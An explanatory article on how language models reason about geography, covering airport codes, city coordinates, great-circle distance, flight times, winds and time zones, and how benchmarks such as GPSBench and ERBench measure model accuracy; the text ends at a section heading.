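# How well language models reason about geography: city locations, distances, flight times and routes

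## What must be known to work out how far apart two cities are and how long the flight takes?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train one by running a neural network over an enormous body of writing and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to plan trips, asking how far Tokyo is from Dubai, how long the flight takes, or in what order to visit six cities. Unless the model is connected to a search engine, a map service or a calculator, it answers from what training stored in its internal numbers.

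Without looking anything up, a model can either recall a distance or compute it. Many web pages give the distance between London and New York, so a model can recall that figure. Hardly any page gives the distance between Djenné in Mali and Parbhani in India, so the model has to compute it from the position of each town and a distance formula. A network can do a little arithmetic internally, in the fixed amount of processing that comes before each piece of text it produces. It can do far more by writing out intermediate results and using them as input for the next step.

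A model can calculate distances accurately from coordinates even if it is poor at matching cities to their coordinates. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models available in January 2026, without tools. Given the coordinates of both places, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave distances that were off by about 0.1% on average. The prompt allowed models to show their working, though GPT-5.1 ran at a low reasoning setting. When asked which city lay at given coordinates, GPT-5.1 was right 2.5% of the time, and the best of the 14, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 23.0% of the time. When given a city's name and one of its two coordinates, no model got the other to within a tenth of a degree more than 12.4% of the time.

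Those low scores may understate how well models locate large cities. The benchmark includes towns with as few as 15,000 inhabitants, and a model that cannot place Parbhani to the nearest 10 km may still place Tokyo well enough. Models can also get the arithmetic wrong when the calculation is longer. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 99.1% on calculating distance from coordinates but only 11.4% when Truong and colleagues asked for a point partway along the route. GPT-5.1 scored 71.4% on that second task.

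### The chain of steps

The question "How long is the flight from NRT to DXB?" contains two IATA codes, the three-letter codes that the airline industry uses for airports and for cities with several airports. A full answer requires five steps.

| Step | Result for NRT to DXB | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Code to city | Narita, outside Tokyo; Dubai | Knowledge |
| City to coordinates | 35.765° N, 140.386° E; 25.253° N, 55.364° E | Knowledge |
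| Coordinates to distance | 7,979 km | Arithmetic |
| Distance to flying time | About 9 h 20 min in still air | Arithmetic, with some knowledge of aircraft and winds |
| Flying time to a feasible schedule | Leave at 22:20, arrive at 05:30 the next day | Knowledge of timetables and time zones, then arithmetic |

Mistakes early in the chain carry through to the end. A misread code makes every later step wrong, but rough knowledge of where cities are is good enough for intercontinental distances, though poor for short ones. One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so placing Dubai one degree too far north changes its distance from Tokyo by at most 1.4%. The same error could change the distance between London and Paris, which are only about 344 km apart, by nearly a third.

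A model can also skip most of these steps by recalling the flight time. Travel sites list many flight durations, so a model may remember that Tokyo to Dubai takes "about eleven hours". Recall has an advantage for this step because a duration copied from a timetable already accounts for wind. But the duration may be for the opposite direction or another season, which on this route can mean an error of more than two hours.

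### From coordinates to distance

Latitude is the angle north or south of the equator, from 0° to 90°. Longitude is the angle east or west of the line through Greenwich, up to 180°. By convention, southern latitudes and western longitudes take a minus sign. The shortest path between two points over the surface of a sphere follows a great circle, a circle whose centre is the centre of the sphere, and the length of that path is the great-circle distance. The haversine formula turns two pairs of coordinates into that length:

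d = 2R · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here d is the great-circle distance and R is the radius of the Earth, usually taken as 6,371 km. φ₁ and φ₂ (phi) are the latitudes of the two places. Δφ is the second latitude minus the first, and Δλ (delta lambda) is the second longitude minus the first. The arcsin, the inverse of the sine, must be in radians, the unit in which a half-turn is π.

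The square root in the formula gives half the length of a straight tunnel through the Earth between the two cities, measured in Earth radii. The arcsin converts this into half the angle between the cities as seen from the Earth's centre, and multiplying by 2R gives the distance along the ground in kilometres.

For Narita (φ₁ = 35.76528°, λ₁ = 140.38556°) and Dubai (φ₂ = 25.25278°, λ₂ = 55.36444°) the calculation runs as follows:

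1. Δφ = 25.25278° − 35.76528° = −10.5125°, and Δλ = 55.36444° − 140.38556° = −85.0211°.
2. sin²(Δφ/2) = 0.00839, and sin²(Δλ/2) = 0.45661.
3. cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ = 0.81142 × 0.90443 = 0.73387.
4. The sum under the root is 0.00839 + 0.73387 × 0.45661 = 0.34348.
5. Its square root is 0.58607, and the arcsin of that is 0.62621 radians.
6. d = 2 × 6,371 km × 0.62621 ≈ 7,979 km.

Almost all of the sum in the fourth line comes from the difference in longitude, so on this route a model that has the longitudes right can get the latitudes somewhat wrong with little effect on the distance. Because the Earth is slightly flattened, a formula for a perfect sphere is slightly inaccurate. Truong and colleagues put its error within 0.5% for most distances, or 40 km here. Route websites give distances similar to the calculated one, with 7,978 km in RotatePilot's *NRT to DXB Route Guide* and 7,975 km on the flight-data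 page *Emirates flight EK 319*.

Measuring a wall map with a ruler would not give this figure. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a degree of longitude spans 111 km at the equator but only 90 km at Narita. Most web maps use a version of the Mercator projection, which draws those lines parallel and so stretches everything away from the equator. On such a map, the straight line from Narita to Dubai measures about 9,550 km at the equator's scale, which is 20% too long.

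Correcting the scale removes most of the error, but some remains because the straight line on the map is not the shortest route. On a Mercator map, it is a rhumb line, a course that keeps one compass direction, in this case west and slightly south. An aircraft that followed it would fly about 8,210 km, some 230 km more than on the great circle, the shortest route. The great circle looks like a detour on the flat map because it leaves Narita towards the west-northwest, although Dubai lies further south, and reaches nearly 40° N over northern China before curving south towards the Gulf.

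### From distance to flying time

The simplest estimate divides the distance by a cruising speed and adds a fixed allowance for climb and descent, when the aircraft is slower:

flying time = d / v + c

A Boeing 787-9 cruises at about 900 km/h, according to a physics blog at the University of Waikato, and other long-haul jets cruise at similar speeds. With v = 900 km/h, the cruise takes 7,979 / 900 = 8.87 hours, or 8 h 52 min. The allowance c is a matter of judgement, but half an hour is a reasonable assumption and brings the total to 9 h 22 min. RotatePilot gives 9 h 29 min for the same route, also without wind. The allowance makes little difference on a flight this long, but it is more than half the total on a 400 km flight, so leaving it out badly underestimates the time for short flights.

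No airline schedules the westbound flight from Tokyo to Dubai at 9 h 22 min. Emirates' *Flight Schedules between Tokyo Narita (NRT) and Dubai (DXB)* lists a winter time of 12 h 10 min westbound and 9 h 25 min eastbound. In the summer timetable, Emirates' *Flight Schedules between Dubai (DXB) and Tokyo Narita (NRT)*, the times are much closer, at 10 h 35 min westbound and 9 h 55 min eastbound. The westbound time changes during the year even though the distance between the airports is fixed and the aircraft is always an Airbus A380. For 2026, *Emirates flight EK 319* lists 12 h 10 min until late March, 11 h 20 min in April and May, 10 h 40 min from June to September, then 11 h 20 min again until the winter timetable returns in late October.

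Most of this pattern comes from the jet stream, a band of fast wind that blows from west to east at about the height where airliners fly. It changes an aircraft's ground speed, its speed over the Earth's surface, but not its speed through the air. An aircraft cruising at 900 km/h into a 250 km/h headwind covers only 650 km of ground in an hour. Penn State's course page *The Subtropical Jet Stream* describes the jet over the western Pacific as the strongest in the world on average. Near Japan its mean speed can exceed 70 metres per second (about 250 km/h) in winter but is far lower in summer. A flight from Narita to Dubai starts by heading directly into this wind.

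By a rough calculation, a steady wind of about 136 km/h along the whole route would produce the winter gap of 2 h 45 min between the two directions, if both flights followed the great circle at an airspeed of 900 km/h. Including the half-hour allowance, the flights would then take 10 h 57 min westbound and 8 h 12 min eastbound, but Emirates schedules over an hour more for each. Even with the wind behind it, the eastbound winter flight is scheduled to take at least as long as the estimate for still air.

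So something other than wind lengthens flights in both directions. Part of the added time comes from extra distance. In *What is the jet stream?*, the climate scientist Woollings explains that pilots save fuel by staying in the jet stream when they fly east and avoiding it when they fly west. Either choice can take them off the great circle. The rest of the added time comes from what a timetable counts as travel time.

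### Three travel times, and two clocks

A flight's duration can be measured in three ways. Time in the air runs from liftoff to touchdown. Gate-to-gate time also includes taxiing at both ends. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Airline On-Time Performance Data*, the official US record, lists these two separately as "in-flight time" and "elapsed time". Door-to-door time runs from home to the hotel. With an hour on the train to Narita, two hours at the airport and another hour between the gate in Dubai and the hotel, the winter flight of 12 h 10 min becomes a journey of more than 16 hours.

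The term "flight time" can be confusing because it includes time on the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air transport, defines it as the time from when an aeroplane first moves for take-off until it comes to rest at the end of the flight. That is nearly the gate-to-gate time, and *flight time — aeroplanes*, an entry reproduced by Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, gives "block to block" time as a synonym. Timetables also use gate-to-gate times. For a departure in March 2026, FlightStats' *(EK) Emirates 319 Flight Details* shows scheduled gate times 12 h 10 min apart and lists runway times separately.

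Airlines can also build slack into the schedule so that a small delay doesn't make the flight late. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, measures this slack as the "block buffer", which the definitions for its *ASPM* flight database give as the scheduled gate-to-gate time minus an optimal time, made up of the planned time in the air plus taxiing without congestion. As a rough illustration, on 4 October 2025 FlightStats' *(EK) Emirates 319 Flight Tracker* showed a westbound flight at cruising height with an expected total time of 10 h 55 min, 25 minutes less than the scheduled 11 h 20 min. If a model answers "ten and a half hours" for that flight, the answer could be a good estimate of the time in the air or a low estimate of the gate-to-gate time, so a fair test must specify beforehand which one is being tested.

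Clock times can also mislead, because airlines print departures and arrivals in local time, and Tokyo is five hours ahead of Dubai. The winter flight to Dubai leaves Narita at 22:20 and lands at 05:30 the next morning. Subtracting one from the other gives 7 h 10 min, which is five hours too short. The solution is to convert both times to a common clock first, usually UTC, the world's reference time. Japan is at UTC+9, so 22:20 in Tokyo is 13:20 UTC. Dubai is at UTC+4, so 05:30 there is 01:30 UTC. The flight therefore takes 12 h 10 min. The return flight leaves at 02:55 and arrives at 17:20, so subtracting local times gives 14 h 25 min, five hours more than the actual 9 h 25 min.

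This mistake also appears on published pages. The booking site HappyFares' *Tokyo to Dubai Flight Schedule* lists the summer departure at 10:30 PM, the arrival at 4:05 AM and the duration as 5 h 35 min. Covering the 7,979 km in that time would require an average speed of more than 1,400 km/h, well above the speed of sound. Language models learn from web text, which may well include pages like this one.

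A feasible schedule also requires the timetable, because departure times can't be calculated from a formula. In the summer timetable, Emirates has one nonstop flight a day from Tokyo to Dubai, which leaves at 22:30 and takes 10 h 35 min. Dubai is five hours behind Tokyo, so the traveller arrives at 04:05 the next morning. Someone who is free in Tokyo at noon in July and knows only the duration and the time difference might expect to arrive at about 17:30 the same day.

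## How can a stated distance or flight time be checked against real data?

Anyone can check a stated distance with two pairs of coordinates and the haversine formula. A flight time is harder, because the right value depends on the airline, the direction, the season and whether timing starts at the gate or on the runway. Both checks need a reference value, or ground truth, and every source of these values is incomplete.

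### Where the reference values come from

Truong and colleagues took their city coordinates from GeoNames, a free database with 4.8 million inhabited places. *GPT4GEO* (Roberts, Das and colleagues, 2023), an early study of OpenAI's GPT-4, used the same database. GeoNames gives each city a single point, however large its area. Users can edit the entries, and one of the websites GeoNames lists as a population source no longer exists, so a test that groups cities by population may rely on old counts.

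OurAirports publishes a table that lists each airport's coordinates, its IATA code and whether it currently has scheduled airline service, according to the site's *Data dictionary*. The site updates the table every night but does not guarantee its accuracy, under the terms in *Open data downloads*. Closed airports stay in the table, so the tester has to filter them out. The city column gives the city an airport serves, which may not be where the airport is.

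Another open table, *airportsdata* (2026), omits closed airports and railway stations, though some stations have IATA codes. OpenFlights' *Airport, airline and route data* includes stations in one of its files, which lists ZMB as Hamburg's main station. If a model gives that answer for ZMB, it matches the OpenFlights file, but a tester who uses only *airportsdata* will not find the code.

None of these airport tables lists departure times. OpenFlights has a table of 67,663 routes, but its supplier stopped sending updates in June 2014 and OpenFlights warns that the data is "of historical value only", so the table can't confirm whether a nonstop flight exists today. The site's daylight-saving rules are an approximation for 2009, so a calculated arrival time can be off by an hour.

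Current schedules come from the airlines, or from companies that collect and sell them. One such company, OAG, covers more than 900 airlines and updates its schedules every 15 minutes, according to OAG's *Flight data sets*. Timetables don't show actual flight times, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics has both scheduled and actual times since 1987 for nonstop domestic flights by the larger US airlines. Its database therefore excludes international routes such as New York to London. The FAA also has actual gate times, but it estimates some of them.

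Recorded tracks show where aircraft actually flew. The OpenSky Network collects the position signals that aircraft broadcast, using more than 7,000 registered receivers run by enthusiasts, academics and institutions around the world. Even a very good receiver reaches only 400–500 km. This leaves large gaps over the oceans, much of Africa and other thinly populated areas (Sun, Olive and colleagues, 2025, *OpenSky Report 2025*). Researchers have often filled these gaps by assuming the aircraft followed a great circle, which hides some of the detours a tester might want to measure.

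Satellite reports can fill part of the coverage gap. In the 2024 data that Sun and colleagues analysed, these reports came from about 2,600 of the region's 52,800 aircraft. They typically arrived every 10 to 15 minutes, whereas ground receivers get a position every second or so. The commercial tracker Flightradar24 has more than 55,000 ground receivers and has added satellite data to cover oceans and polar regions. Near conflict zones, false GPS signals can distort or suppress recorded positions, according to ch-aviation's *Are there known coverage gaps in the flight tracking data feed/report?*.

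### Choices that change the true distance

Even with perfect data, two careful testers can arrive at different true values. On short routes, the largest differences come from measuring between airports instead of city centres. Central Tokyo and central Osaka are about 396 km apart, but Narita and Kansai, two airports that serve them, are about 491 km apart. A model that answers "396 km" is correct if the tester measures between city centres, but 19% too low if the tester measures between those airports. The choice hardly matters on a long route, since starting from central Tokyo instead of Narita changes the distance to Dubai by less than 1%.

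The shape of the Earth matters less. WGS84, the standard ellipsoid, has a radius 21 km larger at the equator than at the poles. The haversine formula assumes a sphere, so compared with WGS84 it overstates north–south distances by about 0.6% near the equator and understates them by about 0.4% near the poles. From London Heathrow to New York JFK, the sphere gives 5,540 km and the ellipsoid 5,555 km, a difference of 0.3%.

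The difference between spherical and ellipsoidal distances is negligible when any answer within 5% passes, but it can matter for the best models. GPT-5.1's average error of about 0.1%, when it had the coordinates, was measured against spherical distances. A model that used the more accurate ellipsoid would show a larger error than that on London–New York.

The distance flown can be much longer than the great-circle distance, which is about 7,830 km between Helsinki and Narita. Finnair has had to fly around Russia since the country closed its airspace to the airline in 2022, and one of its routes crosses the North Pole. The US broadcaster KTVZ puts that route at about 8,000 miles, or 12,900 km. A prompt should therefore specify which distance is meant, since "How far is Helsinki from Tokyo?" normally refers to the great-circle distance and "How far does the plane fly?" refers to the distance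 flown.

### Turning errors into a score

The absolute error is the gap between the answer and the true value, in kilometres or minutes. Dividing that gap by the true value gives the relative error:

relative error = |answer − true value| / true value

The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, is the average of the relative errors over many questions. Truong and colleagues report 1 − MAPE, so a higher score is better, as with accuracy. Their benchmark also sets a distance tolerance of 5 km or 5%, whichever is larger. A tester can count the answers that fall within such a tolerance.

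These measures can disagree about which model is better. In this invented example, Model A is good at long distances and poor at short ones, while Model B is always 8% too high:

| True distance | Model A | A's error | Model B | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 130 km | 30 km (30%) | 108 km | 8 km (8%) |
| 1,000 km | 1,030 km | 30 km (3%) | 1,080 km | 80 km (8%) |
| 8,000 km | 8,240 km | 240 km (3%) | 8,640 km | 640 km (8%) |
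| **Mean absolute error** | | 100 km | | 243 km |
| **MAPE** | | 12% | | 8% |
| **1 − MAPE** | | 88% | | 92% |
| **Within 5 km or 5%** | | 2 of 3 | | 0 of 3 |

Model B scores better on MAPE but worse on every other measure. Its score of 92% could be misread as "92% of answers correct", although none of its answers is within the tolerance. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a percentage treats all scales alike, even though a 5% error means 5 km on a 100 km trip and 500 km on a 10,000 km one. Mean absolute error has the opposite weakness, because a few long routes dominate it.

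MAPE also caps the error at 100% for an answer that is too low, but has no cap for one that is too high. Dropping a zero from a distance gives an error of 90%, while adding one gives 900%. In a test of 100 questions, one extra zero raises the MAPE by nine percentage points. Reporting the median error as well shows whether a few very wrong answers caused a high average.

A percentage error means little without a baseline. In 2023, GPT-4's average error on a sample of European city pairs was 22.8%. When Roberts and colleagues randomly shuffled the true distances among the pairs, the error was 152%. GPT-4's estimates therefore reflected information about the particular pairs, not just the general range of European distances.

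But shuffling is an easy baseline to beat. If the true distances are 500, 1,000 and 2,000 km, random shuffling gives an average error of 75%, while answering "500 km" every time gives 42%. A model that had only learned to guess low would therefore look much better than chance. A good test should also report the best score a single fixed answer can achieve.

The share of questions a model answers also affects its average error. Suppose two models have an average error of 5% on the same 60 easy questions. The first gives no answer to the other 40, while the second answers them with an average error of 20%. The second model's overall error is 11%, more than twice the first's, although the two did equally well on the questions both answered. A fair comparison uses only those shared questions, and a pass rate can count each missing answer as a failure.

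Retries can hide missing answers. Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 40 distances in one prompt and repeated the prompt when it returned too many or too few. That is a reasonable way to measure knowledge of distances, but a user who asks once may get a worse result. Gaps in the reference data can also make results look better. *Iti-Validator* (Gadbail, Desai and Karlapalem, 2025), which checks itineraries against flight data, left out routes for which the data service returned nothing. If those routes are mostly obscure, the remaining test is easier than the full set.

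### Which flight time is the true one?

A stated flight time can be checked against at least three reference values. The physical lower bound is the shortest time an airliner could take to cover the distance with a very strong tailwind, and it can only rule out impossible answers. The scheduled gate-to-gate time is what a traveller usually wants. The observed time is how long one flight took on one day, either from gate to gate or in the air.

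Scheduled and observed flight times between London and New York can differ widely. On 8 January 2015, a British Airways flight from New York reached London in 5 h 16 min, the record at that time according to EnvironmentalResearchWeb (2016). The Telegraph (2016) reported that this was an hour and a half less than scheduled, which puts the schedule at about 6 h 46 min. Taxiing and slack in the timetable probably explain part of the gap, since a record time normally covers only the flight itself. A model that answered "5 h 16 min" would match the observed flight exactly but be 22% below the schedule.

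By a simple calculation, wind usually changes a transatlantic flight time by about half an hour in each direction. Simpson's (2016) commentary on these flight times uses a distance of 5,500 km and an average west wind of 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. At an airspeed of 900 km/h, the cruise would take 6 h 07 min in still air. With the wind, it takes 5 h 40 min eastbound and 6 h 39 min westbound. The headwind adds more time than the tailwind saves because the aircraft spends longer flying against it.

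Winds also vary from day to day. For *Transatlantic flight times and climate change* (2016), the atmospheric scientist Paul Williams fed simulated winds into the kind of routing program that flight planners use. EnvironmentalResearchWeb reported that, before any increase in carbon dioxide, 3.5% of the simulated winter crossings to London took under 5 h 20 min and 8.6% of those to New York took over 7 hours. These times run from take-off to touchdown (Newsweek, 2016), so they are not directly comparable with a timetable. For an observed time, the median of many flights in the same season and direction is a better choice than a single crossing.

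Closed airspace can lengthen a flight more than wind does. Finnair's flight from Helsinki to Tokyo normally took 9.5 to 10 hours, but it took around 13 hours after Russian airspace closed in 2022, according to The Barents Observer's *Finnair takes North Pole detour when avoiding Russia*. In 2026, Finnair's *Airspace closures and your flight* still listed flights to Japan as two to four hours longer than before the closure. A model that answers "nine and a half hours" may have learned a time that was correct from pages written before 2022. If the current time is 13 hours, that answer is 27% too low.

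The detour also depends on the airline. Fortune (2023) reported that Emirates still flew over Russia on its North American routes, while Korean Air and Japan Airlines avoided the country though neither was banned. Cathay Pacific stopped flying over Russia and later resumed. A reference time for an affected route must therefore specify the airline and date as well as the two airports.

If a question asks for the nonstop flight time between two cities that have no nonstop flight, the correct answer is that no such flight exists, and even a plausible number of hours is wrong. If it asks how long the journey takes, the tester must add the flight times and the connection time. With flights of 7 and 6 hours and a minimum connection of one hour, the journey takes at least 14 hours, and the real timetable may make it much longer. OAG sells data on possible connections and the minimum connection time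 at each airport. A tester without such data can ask for the time in still air at a given speed, but this tests calculation rather than knowledge of flights.

### The implied-speed test

Even without a timetable, a tester can catch many impossible answers by dividing the great-circle distance by the time that the model allows:

implied speed = great-circle distance / travel time

Dividing the great-circle distance by the stated flight time gives the minimum average speed the aircraft would need, because no route is shorter than the great circle. For an ordinary long flight, the result is somewhat below cruising speed. Flightradar24 describes an Emirates flight from Dubai to Houston as 13,000 km in 15 and a half hours, or about 840 km/h. A 2015 flight from New York to London averaged about 1,050 km/h with an unusually strong tailwind. An answer that implies a speed above 1,200 km/h is almost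 certainly wrong, since that cut-off allows for even stronger tailwinds.

A 2025 paper by Gadbail and colleagues includes an itinerary that allows 12 hours from Sydney to Frankfurt. The cities' airports are about 16,500 km apart, so the implied speed is 1,375 km/h, which is above the general cut-off. In the same paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini allowed 8 hours from Tokyo to Dubai. That implies 997 km/h, which is within the cut-off but still unrealistic because the route runs against the jet stream. A stricter limit of about 900 km/h for flights into the prevailing wind would catch this error.

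The test is weak on short routes, where taxiing and climbing take up much of the time. London Heathrow and Paris Charles de Gaulle are about 347 km apart, so an answer of 25 minutes from gate to gate implies only 833 km/h and passes. Adding a fixed half hour to the minimum time would rule it out. A low implied speed is also weak evidence of an error, because the time may include a connection or a detour. The outdated answer of nine and a half hours for Helsinki–Tokyo also passes, at 824 km/h.

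Reference values can also be wrong. The broadcaster KTVZ gives the polar route from Helsinki to Narita as 12,900 km, flown in "over 13 hours". Covering that distance in 13 hours would require an average speed of about 990 km/h. A slightly longer flight time lowers the speed a little, but the distance still looks too high. A path from Helsinki over the pole to the Bering Strait and on to Narita measures only about 10,600 km, although an aircraft avoiding Russian airspace would fly somewhat further.

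### Tracing a wrong flight time to its cause

A wrong flight time does not reveal which step went wrong. To find out, the tester can ask about each step separately, in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. For Tokyo to Dubai, the questions might look like this:

| Question | What the prompt supplies | Reference value | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
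| Which airport is NRT? | Code | Airport table | The model doesn't know the code |
| What are Narita's coordinates? | Airport name | Airport table | It doesn't know the location |
| How far apart are these two points? | True coordinates | Haversine formula | It can't do the arithmetic |
| How far is Narita from Dubai's airport? | Airport names | Haversine formula | Poor location knowledge, arithmetic or recall |
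| How long does the flight take in still air? | True distance, speed and allowance | Distance divided by speed, plus the allowance | It can't do the arithmetic |
| How long is Emirates' nonstop flight in January, gate to gate? | Codes, airline and month | Timetable | If all earlier answers are right, it lacks knowledge of winds, routes or schedules |
| At what local time does it land? | Departure time and true duration | Timetable | It gets the time zones wrong |

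Truong and colleagues test arithmetic and place knowledge separately. Testing flight times the same way can distinguish errors that look identical in the final answer.

Suppose a model gives a flight time of 8 hours from Tokyo to Dubai and a distance of 6,800 km. The time follows from the distance, because 6,800 km at 900 km/h plus half an hour is 8 h 03 min. The tester can then apply the haversine formula to the model's own coordinates for the two airports. If the result is close to 6,800 km, the coordinates of one of the airports are wrong. If it is close to the true distance of 7,979 km, the coordinates are good, and the error is in the model's arithmetic or in a wrongly recalled distance. If a model gives the right distance but still gives 8 hours, the error is in the step from distance to time.

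This evidence is indirect, since a model may recall a flight time without working out any distance. A more direct check is to ask for the flight time again with the true distance in the prompt. If the answer improves, the missing distance was at least part of the problem, but if it stays at 8 hours, the distance probably contributed little to the error. Asking for the return flight also helps, because the distance should stay the same while the time should change.

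The choice of city pairs can also mislead. If the European pairs in a test are mostly short and the Asian ones mostly long, a difference in results between the continents may be due to distance. Random sampling makes this worse. In the list that Truong and colleagues used, 37% of the cities are in Asia and only 1% are in Oceania, so they set fixed shares, including 25% for Asia and 5% for Oceania. For one task, they also rotated through four distance bands between 200 and 3,000 km. For another, they grouped cities into those with under 100,000 people, 100,000 to 500,000, and over 500,000.

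A combined test could use those three city sizes, six departure continents and three distance bands: under 1,000 km, 1,000 to 4,000 km, and longer. With 40 pairs in each of the 54 groups, the test would have 2,160 pairs. Some groups would stay small, since few pairs of large cities in Oceania lie within 1,000 km of each other. Even with 40 pairs per group, a gap of a few points between two groups may be chance. In Roberts and colleagues' results for medium-sized South American cities, which also used 40 pairs per group, GPT-4's average error was 28.6%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

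Flight-time questions need pairs of places with nonstop flights between them, and these flights mostly connect large cities. Questions about small towns can still test knowledge of locations and distances, but combining their scores with the flight-time scores would mix two sets of places. To compare a model's distance errors with its flight-time errors, the tester should use only pairs that have both a reference distance and a reference flight time.

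## Do language models know which city an airport code means and where it lies?

Researchers have tested models' knowledge of coordinates far more than their knowledge of airport codes. The models available in January 2026 could usually name the country at a given pair of coordinates, but rarely the town. Researchers do not seem to have published a systematic test of whether models know which city a code such as NRT stands for, so the evidence on codes is indirect.

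### What makes airport codes hard

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, issues the three-letter codes that appear on tickets and baggage tags. IATA (2025) counts more than 12,000 airport codes, about two thirds of the 17,576 possible three-letter combinations. A code with one wrong letter therefore has a good chance of belonging to another real airport. For example, LHR is London Heathrow, but LHV is a small airport in Lock Haven, Pennsylvania.

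Many codes resemble the city's name, such as FRA for Frankfurt, so a model can sometimes guess. Guessing fails in cases like these:

| Code | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ORD | Chicago O'Hare | The code comes from the airport's old name, Orchard Field |
| YYZ | Toronto Pearson | Most large Canadian airports have codes that start with Y |
| SGN | Ho Chi Minh City | The code comes from the city's old name, Saigon |
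| LON | All of London's airports | Each airport also has its own code, such as LHR or LGW |
| BKK | Bangkok Suvarnabhumi | The code used to mean Don Mueang, an older airport about 30 km away |
| SJC and SJO | San Jose in California and San José in Costa Rica | One letter separates airports about 4,800 km apart |

Los Angeles is about 500 km from SJC but about 4,400 km from SJO, so a model that mistook SJC for SJO would give a distance almost nine times too high, even if it did everything else correctly.

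City codes cause a smaller problem because one code can cover several airports. Heathrow and Southend both fall under LON but are about 81 km apart, so "How far is LON from PAR?" has no single correct answer. A model also has to choose an airport when a traveller names only the city.

Codes also change, and new ones appear. Between January 2024 and September 2025, IATA issued 14 codes to Indian airports, including one for Mumbai's second airport. A model trained before a code was issued can't recall it. Training text may also contain old pages on which BKK still means Don Mueang.

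Pilots and air traffic controllers use a second system, the four-letter codes of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Unlike IATA codes, these usually indicate the country in their first one or two letters. Heathrow is EGLL, where EG stands for the United Kingdom, and codes for mainland Japan start with RJ. A model that has learned the prefixes can often name the right country from the code alone. Exceptions include EGYP, the code for a British air base in the Falkland Islands. Prefixes can also change, as Uzbekistan's did in October 2025.

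A model's tokeniser may also make airport codes harder to interpret. This program cuts text into fragments, or tokens, before the model processes it. A common word is often a single token, but a rare code may become two or three. The model can associate ORD directly with Chicago if the code is one token, but if it is split into "OR" and "D", the model has to combine two fragments that also occur in many unrelated words. The split differs between models and can change with capital letters, so "nrt" may be harder than "NRT". It is unclear how much this matters for airport codes.

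### The airport questions in ERBench

The closest published test, *ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), covers ICAO codes. It turned five databases, including one of airports, into questions and tested six models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

For one type of question, the researchers gave a model coordinates and asked whether an airport was there. The correct answer was always yes, so they also checked whether the model's explanation named the right airport. GPT-4 answered yes 68% of the time but named the right airport in only 23% of its explanations. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered yes 71% of the time but named the right airport in almost none of its explanations. The yes-or-no scores are therefore a poor measure of what a model knows.

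GPT-4's wrong explanations could still be roughly right. For one pair of coordinates in Costa Rica, it named Nosara Airport, while the database lists Catsa Airport. The two are about 60 km apart.

A second type of question named an airport and gave four statements, one each about its ICAO code, latitude, longitude and country. The model had to identify the false one. GPT-4 chose correctly 96% of the time, Claude 3 Sonnet 91% and Mistral-7B 13%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

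But a model can often find the false statement without knowing the airport. One example gives an airport the code SCLI, latitude −34.7833, longitude −72.0508 and the country code US. The prefix SC belongs to Chile and the coordinates are in Chile, so the country code must be wrong. GPT-4's 96% may partly measure its ability to spot such contradictions.

Oh and colleagues also asked each model beforehand which airports it knew and left out the rest, so scores on a random sample of airports could be lower. None of the questions required the model to identify a city from an airport code, as a traveller's question about NRT would.

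A direct test would be easy to build from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *World Airport Codes* (2018), which pairs codes with cities and airports. The tester would have to remove local US codes such as 01A, for Afognak Lake in Alaska. The test should include small airports as well as large ones, since a code like JFK appears on far more web pages than the code of a regional airfield. It should also include some unassigned codes, to see whether the model invents airports for them.

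### From a city's name to its coordinates

Once a model has identified the city, it must locate it. Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, tested whether open models could give the coordinates of 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 people. The models completed sentences such as "The geo-coordinates of Kathmandu are", in some runs after three completed examples.

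The best average error came from LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model from Meta with 13 billion internal numbers. Its results varied greatly with the prompt:

| Wording | Examples in the prompt | Cities with an answer | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The latitude and longitude of …" | None | 31% | 386 km |
| "The latitude and longitude of …" | Three | 99% | 1,634 km |
| "The geo-coordinates of …" | None | 89% | 864 km |
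| "The geo-coordinates of …" | Three | 99% | 1,069 km |

The figure of 386 km makes the model look more accurate than it is because it excludes more than two thirds of the cities. For those cities, the model completed the sentence without giving coordinates. For example, one completion stated only that Lobito is in Angola. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that models leave out coordinates they rarely or never saw in training, and that examples in the prompt almost force them to guess.

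If LLaMA-13B placed the first 31% of cities equally well in both runs, its error on the additional cities must have averaged about 2,200 km to bring the overall average up to 1,634 km. This is a rough estimate, because the examples may also have changed the answers for the first group.

Another weakness of the prompts is that they gave the city's name without its country, which makes the model look worse. Birmingham in England and Birmingham in Alabama both have more than 100,000 people and are about 6,800 km apart, so a model could give perfect coordinates for one and be marked wrong by that distance because the question meant the other. If 5% of the answers contained such a mix-up, the mean error would rise by about 340 km, though the median would be much less sensitive.

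Size alone did not determine how accurately a model located cities. OPT-13B, an earlier Meta model with as many parameters as LLaMA-13B, had a mean error of more than 6,000 km when it answered for nearly every city. Two random points on the globe are about 10,000 km apart on average, so its answers were of little use.

In the same year, Roberts and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a smaller set of places and found a clearer link between population and accuracy. They asked for the coordinates of the 30 largest and 30 smallest settlements in a database, plus 100 in between. Errors were larger for smaller settlements, and the worst answer was about 4,000 km off. When given coordinates and asked for the settlement, GPT-4 was wrong in most cases.

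Naming a town from its coordinates is harder than giving its coordinates, because a name is either right or wrong, while a rough idea of where the town is can be enough to give nearly correct coordinates. A model can therefore score low on naming towns and still estimate distances fairly well.

### From coordinates to a place

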